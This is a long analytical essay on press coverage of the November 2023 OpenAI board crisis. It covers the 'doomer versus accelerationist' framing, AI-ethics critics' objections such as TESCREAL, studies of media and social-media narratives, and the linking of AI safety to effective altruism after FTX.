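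Present harms turn up more often, usually in a sentence or two. Allyn listed the dangers of powerful AI as disinformation, massive job loss and impersonation by "bad actors", and did not mention extinction. Job loss is arguably not a present harm, since in 2023 it was still mostly a forecast. Allyn also doubted that OpenAI could become a Silicon Valley success without the concentration of power that its charter warned against. He too described two "tribes", but one put humanity before shareholders and the other wanted to release products as fast as possible. Gebru could have belonged to the first, so a story with two sides did not have to leave her out.

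The Columbia Journalism Review article covers only one present harm, the power of a few large companies, and attributes that concern to critics of the cautious side. They argued that talk of doom could help Microsoft and Google obtain rules that shut out smaller rivals. Ethics critics had been making a related complaint all year, but a reader of the article would have thought it came from accelerationists.

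The Economist treated President Biden's executive order on AI, signed three weeks before the crisis, as a sign that regulators were listening to the doomers. The article described the order's reporting rules for very large models but left out its instructions to federal agencies to act against algorithmic discrimination and study AI's effects on workers. The magazine's two-camp scheme also placed Hugging Face among the apparent sympathisers with accelerationism, although the company's chief ethics scientist was Margaret Mitchell, a leading AI ethics critic and co-author of the Stochastic Parrots paper.

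Other coverage mentioned the critics' concerns without naming the critics. The Peak, a Canadian business newsletter, described a battle between two philosophies and noted that some "doomer" effective altruists had faced criticism for neglecting privacy, copyright and job loss. It treated this neglect as a fault in one camp's priorities and didn't attribute to anyone the view that those issues should come first.

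Reporters had a reasonable excuse for leaving out the ethics critics, who were not on OpenAI's board and had no inside knowledge of it. A journalist trying to find out why four directors had voted as they did had little reason to call them. But several of these articles went well beyond the vote and tried to describe the whole debate about AI. An article that does this should include the people who were in that debate in the spring, whether or not they know anything about the board.

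### A hearing on the all-male board

The critics were easier to find in the coverage once Altman had returned and attention moved to the three men who would oversee him. On 28 November, Fortune (2023) asked board experts about the new directors and listed lack of diversity first among three problems. WIRED interviewed Gebru and Sasha Luccioni, the climate lead at Hugging Face, and Fortune (2023) later reported that several top women in AI had told WIRED they would turn down a seat on the board.

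In a LinkedIn post that VentureBeat quoted, Luccioni also complained that OpenAI's board still had no women but now had "a Big Tech company". She asked whether Clippy, Microsoft's old animated paper clip, would get a seat. Her joke was about Microsoft's new observer as much as about gender, so a story about diversity also included a criticism of corporate power.

Adamczyk and Abrams argued that the board's make-up mattered because OpenAI's directors had unusual control over a very influential company and because people's biases end up in the products they make. They supported this with posts by Emily Bell, a journalism scholar, and Ashley Mayer, a venture capitalist, but did not quote anyone who studies biased AI systems. Citing other outlets' reports, they named three possible new directors: Marissa Mayer, a former chief executive of Yahoo; Laurene Powell Jobs, a philanthropist; and Condoleezza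 Rice, a former US secretary of state.

Appointing any of the three women on that list would have answered the complaint about an all-male board, but none was known for work on the harms of AI. In March 2024 OpenAI did add three women, but the board still had no AI ethics researcher. The three were Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony; and Fidji Simo, the chief executive of Instacart.

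The complaint also did not fit the two-camp story, though few writers remarked on this. The board became all male when Toner and McCauley left, and much of the press had just described both women as effective altruists. VentureBeat pointed out that the headlines had focused on the directors' ties to the movement. It also printed Toner's statement that the directors had not acted out of a wish to slow down OpenAI's work.

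Thorbecke's CNN article is the best evidence that a question about diversity could lead to one about policy. Mitchell told Thorbecke that OpenAI's promise to benefit all of humanity reminded her of a "White savior complex". She suggested giving a working artist a board seat, since artists were already fighting tools that copied their work. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to track the harms of AI, said AI was already making decisions about people's lives, including who gets a job, medical insurance or a mortgage. She warned that a seat without power to decide anything was "window dressing". She went on to say that self-regulation was not enough and called on governments to legislate.

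The article gives both women a good deal of space, and two members of Congress, Emanuel Cleaver and Barbara Lee, had by then written to OpenAI linking the industry's lack of diversity to bias in its systems. The critics were therefore quoted on more than the number of women. But Buolamwini's demand for legislation comes in the last two paragraphs, under a headline about "wealthy, White men". The article treats the critics' view as a position but does not compare it with the doomers' or the accelerationists'. None of the eight articles does. A reader would have had to combine two kinds of story to see that Buolamwini, Andreessen and Yudkowsky were disagreeing about the same technology and what governments should do about it.

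Being quoted on diversity is therefore less useful to a critic than being quoted on AI policy, even when the critic uses the opportunity well. The journalist has asked who should govern OpenAI, so the critic has to connect any point about mortgages or copyright to that question, and an editor short of space can cut the point without damaging the story.

The same thing happened that December in a dispute over a New York Times who's who of the people behind the modern AI movement. All twelve were men, and many of the objections concerned missing women scientists, above all Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, whose image database ImageNet helped to start the boom in machine learning. That was a strong complaint about who gets credit. The list was just as selective about ideas. It included Yudkowsky, the best-known figure warning of human extinction, and investors such as Peter Thiel, but none of the leading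 ethics critics. Adding Li would have corrected the injustice to women in the field, but the ethics critics would still have been missing.

### What people posted about Altman

The fullest study of public discussion during the crisis concerns social media. In *How AI is imagined by industry during the Sam Altman controversy*, Stanusch and Rogers (2026) collected about 1,900 posts from LinkedIn and 1,700 from X. They were looking for what scholars of technology call "imaginaries", shared visions of what a technology will become, with their own heroes and stock examples. They chose the Altman affair because people in a public quarrel tend to state assumptions they otherwise leave unsaid.

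About a month after Altman's dismissal, the researchers searched LinkedIn for his name as plain text, as a hashtag and as a tag addressed to him. They then drew a network that linked two hashtags if people used them in the same post, so that topics people raised together formed clusters. They closely read ten posts from each major cluster and the 50 posts tagging Altman that had drawn the most comments, likes and reposts.

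X had closed its data service for researchers, so the team found accounts through organisations. They ran six Google searches, for AI research, justice, safety, ethics, risk and harms, and took the first 50 results of each. This gave them 101 organisations, including companies, charities and government bodies. They looked for three people with X accounts at each one, in the order the organisation's website listed them, and collected their posts from 16 November to early January. Only about 280 of the 1,700 posts mentioned Altman or OpenAI. The team grouped these by who had reposted whom and read the most liked posts from the two most prominent accounts in each group.

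Three themes stood out on LinkedIn. Stanusch and Rogers call the first *longtermism*, which usually means the view that protecting the far future is a moral priority. They use it more loosely for talk of imminent AGI, the rumoured Q* breakthrough, and a choice between aligning superintelligent machines with human values and facing extinction. The second, *techno-hagiography*, is hero worship of technologists. Posts portrayed Altman as a lone genius who had returned from exile in triumph, and one user portrayed him as a "Tech Hercules". The third, *regulatory ambivalence*, is the view that somebody should govern AI, but that governments are too incompetent to do it and the job should be left to the industry.

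Longtermism also appeared on X, but two other themes there opposed the industry. People expressing *governing urgency* distrusted self-regulation and corporate lobbying and wanted governments to act. *Intersectionality* covered complaints about discrimination and the dominance of white men in technology companies, including from critics who saw anti-Palestinian bias in OpenAI's silence over an employee's posts. A smaller theme mixed awe at the scale of the models with worries about copyright and how little anyone understood their workings.

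Accelerationism is not among the themes they named. Some of what they call hero worship or distrust of regulators would have pleased an accelerationist, and another researcher might have grouped the posts differently. But longtermism and the worship of Altman appeared in the same cluster of LinkedIn hashtags. The two-camp story puts them on opposite sides, because in that story the people who feared extinction fired him. Sharing a cluster does not prove that the same people held both views, but it suggests that ordinary users had no trouble discussing superintelligence and celebrating Altman together.

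Stanusch and Rogers think the industry deflected criticism in two ways. It moved attention to future dangers, which made present ones look small, or it admitted a problem and presented itself as the best party to solve it. Ethics critics make a similar charge against the two-camp story, and Stanusch and Rogers cite Gebru's work when they describe longtermism. Their study shows which themes people raised during the crisis, but it has no comparable data from before November, so it cannot show that one theme displaced another.

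The concern with ethics on X is also partly a product of the method. Searching for accounts with the terms "AI ethics", "AI justice" and "AI harms" will find people who care about those things. The LinkedIn search did not have this bias, and demands for outside regulation and for diversity did not emerge as themes there. The difference may come from the platforms, since people go to LinkedIn to impress employers, or from the search methods.

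Even with that tilt, they found no mention of AI's effects on the climate or on labour relations. News coverage was slightly better. Goudarzi mentioned workers and the environment, and Thorbecke suggested hearing from union leaders. Still, if accounts chosen partly for their interest in harms were not posting prominently about labour, reporters are hardly the only ones to blame for leaving it out. However, the close readings used small samples, and the accounts were English-language, mostly Western and often run by chief executives and managers, so they were unlikely to include, for example, a campaigner for data workers in Nairobi.

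### What was already true before the crisis

Ethics critics could be missing from the November 2023 coverage because the crisis displaced them or because reporters already rarely quoted them. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) provides part of a baseline. It draws on 5,846 articles mentioning AI from 18 of the most visited English-language news sites, published in the six months before and after ChatGPT's launch. The monthly count rose from 132 articles to 842.

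The researchers used software to sort 49,120 sentences by the kind of situation described. The word "warns", for example, implies somebody giving a warning and something they are warning about. Linguists call the template for each kind of situation a frame, a narrower idea than the frames media scholars study. The share of articles with at least one frame related to danger, deception, weapons or crime rose from 37.7% to 44.8%.

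Two people then read 400 of the danger-related sentences. They judged AI to be the source of the danger in about a third of the sentences from before ChatGPT and about two thirds of those from after it. Part of the increase came from practical matters such as fraud and cheating in exams. Vague threats, with no indication of what AI might do, also roughly doubled, from 13% to 28% of the sentences by one reader's count and from 16% to 30.5% by the other's.

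So journalists were already writing more about danger, and more vaguely, before most of them had heard of effective accelerationism. The data end in May 2023, six months before the dismissal, leave out paywalled papers such as The New York Times, and do not separate bias or labour from other harms. But both kinds of worry had been growing together, which counts against the idea that the crisis turned a press concerned with practical problems into one preoccupied with doom.

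Ryazanov and colleagues summarise an older study by Brennen and colleagues, which examined 30 years of British and American coverage and found that the ten most cited AI scholars received 70% of the media attention given to AI experts. Women made up 6% of the experts in the sample, and academics had less of a voice than people from industry. Many of the best-known ethics critics are women working in universities or nonprofits, so they were at a disadvantage with reporters long before the board crisis.

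The argument about speed also predates the crisis. In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) analysed 371,312 newspaper articles and about 1.4 million posts from verified Twitter accounts, and interviewed AI professionals in 2021 and again in mid-2023. They identified three main debates, over how people build AI, what sort of thing it is and how people should use it. In the last, the most prominent question was whether to slow AI down or speed it up. The newspaper articles run to June 2024, but the posts and interviews all predate Altman's dismissal.

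A debate about speed can include present harms. Anthis and colleagues cite a study of AI news by Gilardi and colleagues, who proposed four narratives: existential risk, effective accelerationism, immediate societal risks, and a balanced view of risks. The third is roughly the ethics critics' position. Researchers could identify it as a separate narrative in AI news, so it was also available to reporters.

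OpenAI's language might seem to offer clearer evidence of displacement. In *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026) counted words in 424 articles published on OpenAI's website between December 2015 and July 2025. They conclude that OpenAI came to discuss ethics in terms of safety and alignment, displacing concerns about justice.

| Mentions on OpenAI's website | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
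|---|---|---|---|---|
| "ethics" and related words | 2 | 0 | 1 | 7 |
| "safe" and "safety" | 24 | 64 | 384 | 687 |
| "risk" | 12 | 45 | 203 | 386 |

These counts from Wilfley and colleagues show a surge in talk of safety, but they do not show that it displaced talk of ethics, which was rare throughout. The word "ethics" and its variants appeared in 16 of the 424 articles, with a peak of seven mentions in 2024, the year after the crisis. That peak partly reflects an announcement about a new compliance officer whose previous job title at Uber included the word "Ethics". OpenAI's research publications used such words more often, in 31 of 180, but usually in passing.

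Word counts can also mislead. The paper reports a burst of the word "policy" in 2017, when it mostly meant the rule by which a trained program chooses its next action, not government policy. Similarly, OpenAI may have written about bias under the heading of safety, in which case the label changed more than the subject. The figures are totals, so they also rise when the company publishes more. Uses of "safety" rose sixfold from 2022 to 2023, but the crisis lasted only five days in late November 2023, and OpenAI also released GPT-4 and Altman testified to the Senate that year.

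### How much was the crisis's doing?

The strongest criticism of the crisis coverage is that journalists who explained the rival schools of thought on AI described only two, when many readers must have been learning about them for the first time. Some of the same news organisations had quoted Gebru, Bender and Whittaker six months earlier, so they knew there were others. CNN had asked Hinton about Gebru's warnings in May. It went back to Gebru's former colleague Mitchell in December, but to ask about the board.

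None of these studies measured whether this did lasting damage. To find out, someone would need to count how often the same newspapers quoted a fixed list of ethics critics in each month of 2023 and 2024, as a share of all the AI experts they quoted. A drop in November that lasted into the spring would support the claim that the two-camp story pushed the critics out, while a decline that began in the summer, after the extinction statement, would suggest that the earlier quarrel was the cause. The count would also have to separate quotations about AI from quotations about boards, because December's articles on the three white men on the new board would otherwise inflate the critics' share.

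## What did ethics critics say was wrong with the two-camp story?

Some critics whom reporters had not called wrote their own articles. On 22 November 2023, as news of Altman's return was spreading, The Scotsman published one by Gina Helfrich, a programme manager at the University of Edinburgh's Centre for Technomoral Futures. She objected to how journalists had described the AI debate when explaining why the board dismissed Altman, but she offered no explanation of her own for the dismissal.

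### Helfrich's third perspective

In the University of Edinburgh's *OpenAI corporate chaos reveals the war between AI ‘doomers’ and ‘boomers’*, Helfrich described the two camps in the usual way, then pointed out that both believe AGI is about to arrive, which she did not think was anywhere close to happening. She called existential risk "largely a bugbear and a distraction", but she thought AI could improve people's lives if companies and governments handled it responsibly. She wanted regulators to focus on harms AI was already causing, such as psychological damage to the gig workers who clean up generative models, biased output, and the models' heavy use of water and carbon.

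The Economist's labels did not fit people who wanted strict rules but played down the risk of extinction. Helfrich knew that her emphasis on reducing risk might make her sound like a doomer, and she carefully explained how her view differed.

Her British readers had seen a similar dispute three weeks earlier, when the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, hosted a summit on AI safety. Helfrich thought the summit had focused on existential risk, and people who shared her concerns had organised an "AI Fringe" around it. Farrell (2023), in *The Singularity is Nigh!*, criticised the summit in much the same way. He also described a group on the margins of the Fringe, brought together by the British technology thinker Rachel Coldicutt, that discussed communities, transparency and power. The group wanted to "make AI work for eight billion people, not eight billionaires". Farrell's essay is a good account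 of what the debate between "doomers and boomers" left out, and it appeared in The Economist, the magazine that popularised the phrase.

Even three camps can be too few. In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) examined a different pair of stereotypes, the ethics critic who cares about bias and the alignment researcher who cares about extinction. They found that many people match neither. Someone might think that AI companies have too much power, that open-source models are dangerous and that nobody can measure intelligence, and no single label would predict all three opinions. The researchers also listed other groups, including security professionals, open-source developers, regulators and people outside rich countries.

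They also found a good deal of agreement. Both stereotyped groups think technology companies usually neglect their responsibilities, and they support many of the same policies. Some researchers already work on both kinds of danger under the name "sociotechnical AI safety". The paper does not estimate how many people hold mixed views, so it is better evidence that such people exist than that they are typical.

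This reply strengthens Helfrich's complaint about the coverage, since it means journalists left out even more than she said. But it weakens her case for the word "distraction", which implies that attention to catastrophe takes attention away from present harms. Bristow and colleagues treat that as an open, testable question.

### Two camps or one family?

Molly White, a critic of the cryptocurrency industry, thought the camps were much more alike than the coverage suggested. In *Effective obfuscation*, published in Citation Needed within a week of Altman's return, she argued that effective altruists and accelerationists both assume a super-powerful AGI is imminent, and that expecting AI to kill everyone or cure every disease leaves people little attention for hidden workers, biased algorithms or artists' rights. White called this "incredibly convenient" for those who profit from AI. She also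 distrusted both philosophies because their followers could use them to justify almost anything, including getting rich. She wrote that there were "far more than two sides" and recommended listening to researchers such as Gebru, Mitchell and Bender.

The writer Cory Doctorow took up her argument on 27 November in Pluralistic's *The real AI fight*, comparing the camps to Tweedledum and Tweedledee. He did not oppose AI as such, and praised a human rights group for using a language model to search wrongful conviction files for the names and roles of police officers. He exaggerated the resemblance between the camps when he wrote that accelerationists also believe AI could annihilate humanity. Verdon, the founder of effective accelerationism, put the probability at "zero or near zero".

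Verdon's estimate appears in *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*, which the philosopher Émile Torres, a former member of the longtermist movement, wrote for Truthdig after the crisis. Torres made the most detailed case that the two camps belong together, and called the fight between them a "family dispute". On an imaginary map of ideologies five feet square, Torres put effective altruism and accelerationism about an inch apart, with AI ethics about three feet away from both.

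Torres and Gebru had already coined a name for the family, TESCREAL, an acronym of seven overlapping movements and beliefs:

- transhumanism, the aim of using technology to give people radically new abilities, such as an unlimited lifespan
- extropianism, a libertarian version of transhumanism that flourished around 1990
- singularitarianism, the expectation that self-improving AI will bring a sudden break in human history
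- cosmism, which in its modern form hopes that people will merge with machines and remake the universe
- rationalism, the community around Yudkowsky that studies how to reason better
- effective altruism
- longtermism, with its priority on the far future

Gebru and Torres published the full argument in 2024, in a special issue of the journal First Monday. *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024) quotes the issue's editors, who complained that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists limit what computer scientists can say in mainstream publications.

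In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Jaiswal (2025) reports Gebru and Torres's argument that twentieth-century eugenicists developed transhumanism and that the other ideologies are closely connected to it. Gebru and Torres think all of them have inherited an obsession with IQ and some of the eugenicists' prejudices. They also show that many of the same people belong to several of these movements, and that current and former billionaires have given them tens of billions of dollars.

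The movements also share a vision of the future in which AGI brings either utopia or apocalypse. Gebru and Torres call these "two sides of the same coin", because prominent people who warn that AGI could cause extinction often still think its potential benefits make it worth building. In the Truthdig conversation *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Torres said that doomers and accelerationists want much the same future and differ mainly over how likely AGI is to kill everyone. Gebru and Torres conclude that this vision drives the race to build AGI, though Torres accepts in Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* that Microsoft and Google also want profits.

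The last part of the argument is that the race to build AGI does harm. Engineers can test a system built for a particular job, but they cannot design a complete test for one that is supposed to do everything. Building such a system also takes enormous quantities of data and energy, and Gebru and Torres argue that this most harms people who are already marginalised. By presenting AGI as a safety problem, companies can call themselves protectors of humanity while they release unsafe products and gain power. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, from Gebru's institute DAIR, accuses the movement of using the language of safety to "evade accountability". On this view, it matters little which camp wins, because a small circle of technologists would decide the future either way.

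Ethan Zuckerman, a faculty associate at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, brought the acronym to a wider audience in a January 2024 essay for Prospect. He thought both camps sincerely believed they were protecting countless future people, but he doubted that anyone could solve problems so far from their own experience. He cited the long record of failure in international development, where outsiders have imported solutions that did not fit. Unlike White, he did not argue that both camps expect AGI soon.

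Zuckerman's own long-term worry was about the text that models learn from. Companies had trained models such as Meta's LLaMA on text from 15 million websites. The Washington Post and the Allen Institute for AI analysed that text and found that its leading sources included Google's patent database, Wikipedia and large American and British newspapers. Zuckerman feared that models trained on this material would shape what people know and discover for a long time, so he wanted developers to gather knowledge from marginalised people in poorer countries. His worry shows that a person can care about AI's effects on future generations without belonging to either camp.

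### Shared beliefs and opposite policies

In *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, Ozy Brennan, who writes sympathetically about effective altruism, accepted part of this argument. Brennan agreed that Yudkowsky and Andreessen share assumptions that outsiders may not notice, such as that human minds are not unique and that humanity's descendants should spread across the stars. But Brennan pointed out that Republicans and Democrats would also look alike to a medieval peasant, because both believe in elections and free speech. No government could satisfy both Yudkowsky, who wants to pause AI research indefinitely, and Andreessen, who thinks delaying it will lead to deaths.

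How close the two camps look depends on what one measures. Brennan notes that Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one. Torres would therefore be close to Yudkowsky and far from Andreessen if they were grouped by their policies towards AGI.

Two of Torres's own examples support Brennan. In 2000 Yudkowsky founded an organisation whose explicit mission was originally to speed up the arrival of AI. Torres sees this as a sign of kinship with the accelerationists, but it also shows that a person can keep most of the same beliefs about the future and reverse their position on building AI, as Yudkowsky did once he decided that AGI would probably be fatal. Shear, OpenAI's interim chief executive during the crisis, described himself as a doomer who was "basically e/acc on literally everything except the attempt to build a human level" AGI. The exception is large for someone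 running OpenAI, because the company exists to build AGI.

Torres acknowledges that the camps' differences over risk and regulation are not trivial. The disagreement over the two-camp story is partly about which differences matter. The camps may well look closely related to someone asking whose hopes for the future shape the industry, but a legislator deciding whether to license powerful models has more reason to care about the policies they disagree on.

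The argument from ancestry is weaker. Bristow and colleagues reply that "good and bad ideas can be knotted together", and that people can separate them. They borrow the philosopher John Rawls's distinction between a concept, a general idea such as justice, and a conception, a particular interpretation of it. A critic can reject a conception of AI safety that involves digital people and galactic civilisation, and keep the general idea that powerful machines should not do terrible damage. Hinton and Bengio fear catastrophe without sharing this ancestry. Gebru and Torres themselves say that not everyone trying to build AGI shares the ideologies behind it.

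None of these critics investigated why the board had dismissed Altman. Torres attributed the ideological explanation to the media, Doctorow called it alleged, and Zuckerman wrote that a debate between two schools "appeared to be" at the centre of the affair. If the directors acted mainly because they could not trust Altman, the view that the camps are closely related explains the dismissal no better than the view that they are opposed.

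### Who gained from the crisis?

Ed Zitron, who runs a public relations agency and writes a technology newsletter, was more interested in who controlled OpenAI afterwards. He wrote in Scientific American that a nonprofit had been "defanged by a conspiracy of extremely rich people" who disliked one of its personnel decisions. Microsoft had paid only a fraction of its latest $10 billion investment, much of it as credit for Microsoft's cloud computers, so OpenAI could not easily risk displeasing it. He thought Microsoft's new observer seat would give Nadella direct influence even without a vote.

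Yet Zitron also called the outcome "a resounding victory" for effective accelerationists. He used the term for people who want growth regardless of the consequences, so it meant little more than "the investors." He objected to the importance people gave to philosophy, but he still named the same winner as the two-camp story.

Ethan Fulton made a related argument in The Gazelle, a student newspaper, a week after Altman's return. He pointed out that if OpenAI's staff had followed Altman to Microsoft, Microsoft would in effect have turned its 49% stake into full ownership without buying OpenAI or facing an antitrust lawsuit. Altman's return prevented this. Fulton, too, thought disagreements over safety had probably contributed to the crisis. He and Zitron thought the ideological explanation drew attention away from a more important result, though neither set out to show that it was false.

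The ethics critics were right that money explains much of how Altman got his job back. But "a conspiracy of extremely rich people" leaves out the hundreds of employees who threatened to resign. Microsoft's offer of jobs made their threat believable, and many had valuable shares to protect, but without the employees, the investors would have had much less power over a board they could not remove.

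Zitron's account is also awkward for anyone who wants to limit corporate power, because the four directors used a legal power over the chief executive of one of the world's most valuable start-ups, against the wishes of its largest investor. Whatever they believed about extinction, they were trying to hold a company to account. WIRED's *Sam Altman’s Second Coming Sparks New Fears of the AI Apocalypse* reported that their defeat worried both people who feared existential risk and those who wanted AI regulation. Both groups had reason to want a board mostly independent of the business. The board's failure supports Buolamwini's call for legislation.

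Bristow and colleagues make a more careful version of the distraction argument. They say that talk of existential risk helps technology companies whether or not the risk is real. It serves as advertising, attracts recruits and investors, and lets executives call for regulation of future machines while avoiding questions about copyright and surveillance. News organisations also benefit, because frightening stories attract readers.

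All this is a reason to check such warnings, but they may still be true. The association with doomers also did not always help OpenAI. Even before the crisis, its leaders were worried about the company's links to effective altruism.

The argument about power has since spread well beyond academics and newsletter writers. *Jasmine Sun on what the people building AI really believe*, a 2026 interview, describes "AI populists" in the United States who see AI as the latest way for corporate elites to concentrate their power. They have mostly expressed this view through protests and votes against data centres, though a few people have turned to violence.

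### What faster progress does to these arguments

Helfrich's confidence in 2023 that AGI was nowhere near is hard to justify now. As of December 2026, AI systems often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. They are still weaker at open-ended work whose results are hard to check, and people disagree about what would count as AGI. Doctorow's scepticism looks even worse. He compared expecting superintelligence from a bigger next-word predictor to expecting faster and faster horses to produce a locomotive.

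This also weakens White's complaint that both camps assume AGI is close. In 2023 she could present that assumption as peculiar to Silicon Valley, but it is now a reasonable forecast that someone can accept without knowing or caring about transhumanism.

Rapid progress takes away Helfrich's simplest reason for calling existential risk a distraction. To defend her priorities today, she would need to argue that catastrophe is unlikely even if AGI is close, or that regulators can do more good by working on present harms. Rapid progress does not prove that AGI would be catastrophic, however, and Andreessen could see it as a reason for hope.

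The harms she lists do not depend on when AGI arrives. A worker who reads descriptions of abuse so that a chatbot will not repeat them suffers the same damage however capable the chatbot becomes. A biased hiring system stays biased when other models improve, and better AI may persuade more employers to use such systems. Helfrich's point about the coverage also holds whether or not she was right about AGI, because journalists left out her position.

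Gebru and Torres's argument about testing has become more pressing as general-purpose systems have spread. Toner would probably disagree with Gebru about effective altruism, but she made a similar complaint about the companies when, under oath, she compared building AI models to alchemy.

Some later critics make arguments that don't depend on when AGI might arrive. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) argues that researchers should choose more specific goals and involve more disciplines and communities in choosing them. Even if a company built AGI tomorrow, people could still object that they had no say in the decision. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, write that they take both current and long-term risks seriously, but want the debate to focus on who is accountable for AI systems.

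The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* gives sceptics another argument. It distinguishes what AI can do from how quickly people adopt it, and argues that adoption is slow where mistakes are dangerous. A sceptic can therefore accept that models are improving very fast and still expect institutions to have time to adapt. That prediction depends more on how soon hospitals, courts and power companies let AI make decisions than on how capable the next model is.

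## Did the story tie AI safety to effective altruism's damaged reputation?

Critics of the two-camp story also say that it harmed the people who warn of catastrophe from AI, by tying their cause to effective altruism, which FTX had already disgraced. The board dismissed Altman only about two weeks after Bankman-Fried was convicted, and three days after the dismissal Fortune was comparing OpenAI's crisis with the collapse of FTX.

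### From Bankman-Fried to AI safety

Linking a cryptocurrency fraud to AI safety as a whole takes several steps, and some are much sounder than others. Bankman-Fried's connection to effective altruism is well documented, since he publicly professed its ideas and helped fund its work. That doesn't show that those ideas led him to steal. Roberts, who wrote the Fortune article, called Bankman-Fried's high-minded talk "flimflam to justify robbing people". If Roberts is right, the philosophy was more a cover story than a motive.

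Toner and McCauley's ties to the movement are also on record. But the board needed four votes to dismiss Altman, and the claim that these two voted that way because they were effective altruists is an inference. The sworn evidence points mainly to distrust of Altman.

The step from the dismissal to AI safety as a whole is the weakest. Even if two directors had voted purely out of effective altruist conviction, their votes would not be evidence of whether Hinton and Bengio, who did not come to their fears through effective altruism, were right about the danger.

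Bankman-Fried's foundation had given grants to people working on AI risk. This link between FTX and AI safety was more direct and better documented than the one through OpenAI. Anyone who wanted to discredit the field could have pointed it out in 2022, and the OpenAI crisis gave them a chance to raise it again before a much larger audience.

### FTX in the coverage of OpenAI

Roberts edited Fortune's cryptocurrency coverage. His article of 20 November, *OpenAI's crackup is another black eye for effective altruism*, led a daily newsletter for readers who had been following FTX for a year. He began by noting that a start-up founded by a man called Sam had imploded for the second November in a row. He called this "just a funny coincidence", but said the two companies shared a link to effective altruism.

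Roberts was careful to write that "at least two" directors had ties to effective altruism, that OpenAI's case was more complicated than FTX's, and that nobody could be sure how much the movement had contributed to the crisis. He did not know whether Sutskever belonged to it, so he relied on anecdotes from The Atlantic. Sutskever had led employees in a chant of "Feel the AGI!" at a 2022 holiday party and had burned a wooden effigy representing an AI that does not meet human objectives. Roberts saw a "penchant for cult-like behavior" in this. But leading a chant in praise of AGI fits the doomer label poorly, and neither story concerns effective altruism.

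He thought it a safe bet that the debacle would make the movement even less popular. This could happen whether or not effective altruists had caused any of it, because readers only had to see the two names together often enough.

Roberts also quoted Brian Armstrong, the chief executive of Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange that had competed with FTX. Armstrong wrote that if this was really "some EA, decel, AI safety coup", the board had destroyed $80 billion of value. "Decel", short for decelerationist, is an accelerationist insult for people who want slower progress. His claim was conditional, but he treated three different groups as one.

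Semafor reported that week that effective altruism was in its second major crisis, after FTX. It quoted Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who has given millions to nonprofits linked to the movement. "The OpenAI governance crisis highlights the fragility of voluntary EA-motivated governance schemes," he said, adding that the world should not rely on them to work as intended.

Tallinn was talking only about an arrangement in which a company agrees to let a nonprofit overrule it. That arrangement had failed the first time anyone seriously used it. His remark supports binding regulation, which many effective altruists already wanted. A hurried reader could take it for a big donor turning on his own movement, but some of the movement's members pointed out after reading the article that he had not criticised effective altruism itself.

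Tallinn also cited a prediction market where traders thought the affair had been bad for AI risk, though he said he remained confused. The market is weak evidence because a few enthusiastic users can move its price. Semafor reported that Bankman-Fried was one of the website's backers, so Tallinn's remark came with a reminder of FTX. The article also said D'Angelo had deep ties to effective altruism. At least one reader from the movement objected, and other reporters had found no such ties.

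On 22 November The Wall Street Journal published McMillan and Seetharaman's (2023) *How a Fervent Belief Split Silicon Valley*. The rest of the headline stated as fact that this belief, effective altruism, had "fueled the blowup at OpenAI", although Roberts had written two days earlier that the movement's contribution was hard to know.

Four days later, and nine days after the dismissal, Spiked's *Sam Altman and the cult of effective altruism* (2023) cited the Journal's detail that some effective altruists live together or start businesses together as evidence that the movement was a cult. It compared the movement with the QAnon conspiracy theory, which it described as less dangerous in one respect because most people recognise QAnon as deranged. Its main objection was that politicians, civil servants and think tanks took the movement's "apocalyptic fantasies" seriously, and it used the story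 of the four directors as a reason for governments to ignore warnings about AI.

Writers continued to link the two scandals. In January, Fortune (2024) used OpenAI to illustrate what it considered a basic flaw in effective altruism: a philosophy that relies on individual contributions tends to lose to market forces. This was a kinder version of the story, in which the movement was weak rather than sinister. Later that year, The New Atlantis' *Shouldn't charity serve the needs of recipients, not givers?* listed the fraud and the dismissal together as signs that effective altruism had "fallen from grace". It said the movement had "reportedly" driven directors to fire Altman because he took safety too lightly.

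### What the public knew

The link to effective altruism could damage AI safety's reputation with the general public only if people knew what effective altruism was, and hardly anyone did. The best measurements of public awareness come from Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that works closely with the movement. It has an interest in the results, but its methods are stricter than those of most pollsters and produce lower estimates of how many people know about the movement.

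The researchers show people a list of terms and ask which they have heard of. The list includes an invented term, "Globally Neutral Advocacy", which about 8% of Americans claim to recognise. Anyone who picks effective altruism and says they understand it must then explain it in their own words. Between February and April 2025, 12% of roughly 5,600 US adults claimed to have heard of effective altruism, but only 1% to 2% could give a loosely accurate explanation.

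A similar poll in early October 2023, six weeks before the dismissal, found that about 16% claimed to have heard of effective altruism and between 1% and 3% appeared to know what it was. So there is no sign that the crisis made the movement famous. A YouGov poll of 1,000 people had suggested that 22% of Americans were familiar with it, but didn't check whether they were.

Those who did know the movement mostly liked it. In *Pulse 2024*, an earlier round of the same survey with 4,890 respondents, 51% of those who passed the strictest test were positive and 38% were negative. In 2025, between 65% and 70% were positive and 20% to 28% were negative, depending on how strictly the researchers judged the explanations. The researchers found no reliable change, and the apparent recovery is based on few people, since 1% of 5,600 is only 56.

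The FTX fraud probably hurt effective altruism's reputation. Among people who passed the strictest test in 2025, those who had also heard of FTX rated the movement 4.4 on average, compared with 5.6 among those who had not. The fraud may not explain the whole difference, since people who follow business news could be more sceptical of the movement for other reasons. Rethink Priorities gave no such comparison for the OpenAI crisis, so its surveys cannot show whether the crisis also hurt the movement's reputation.

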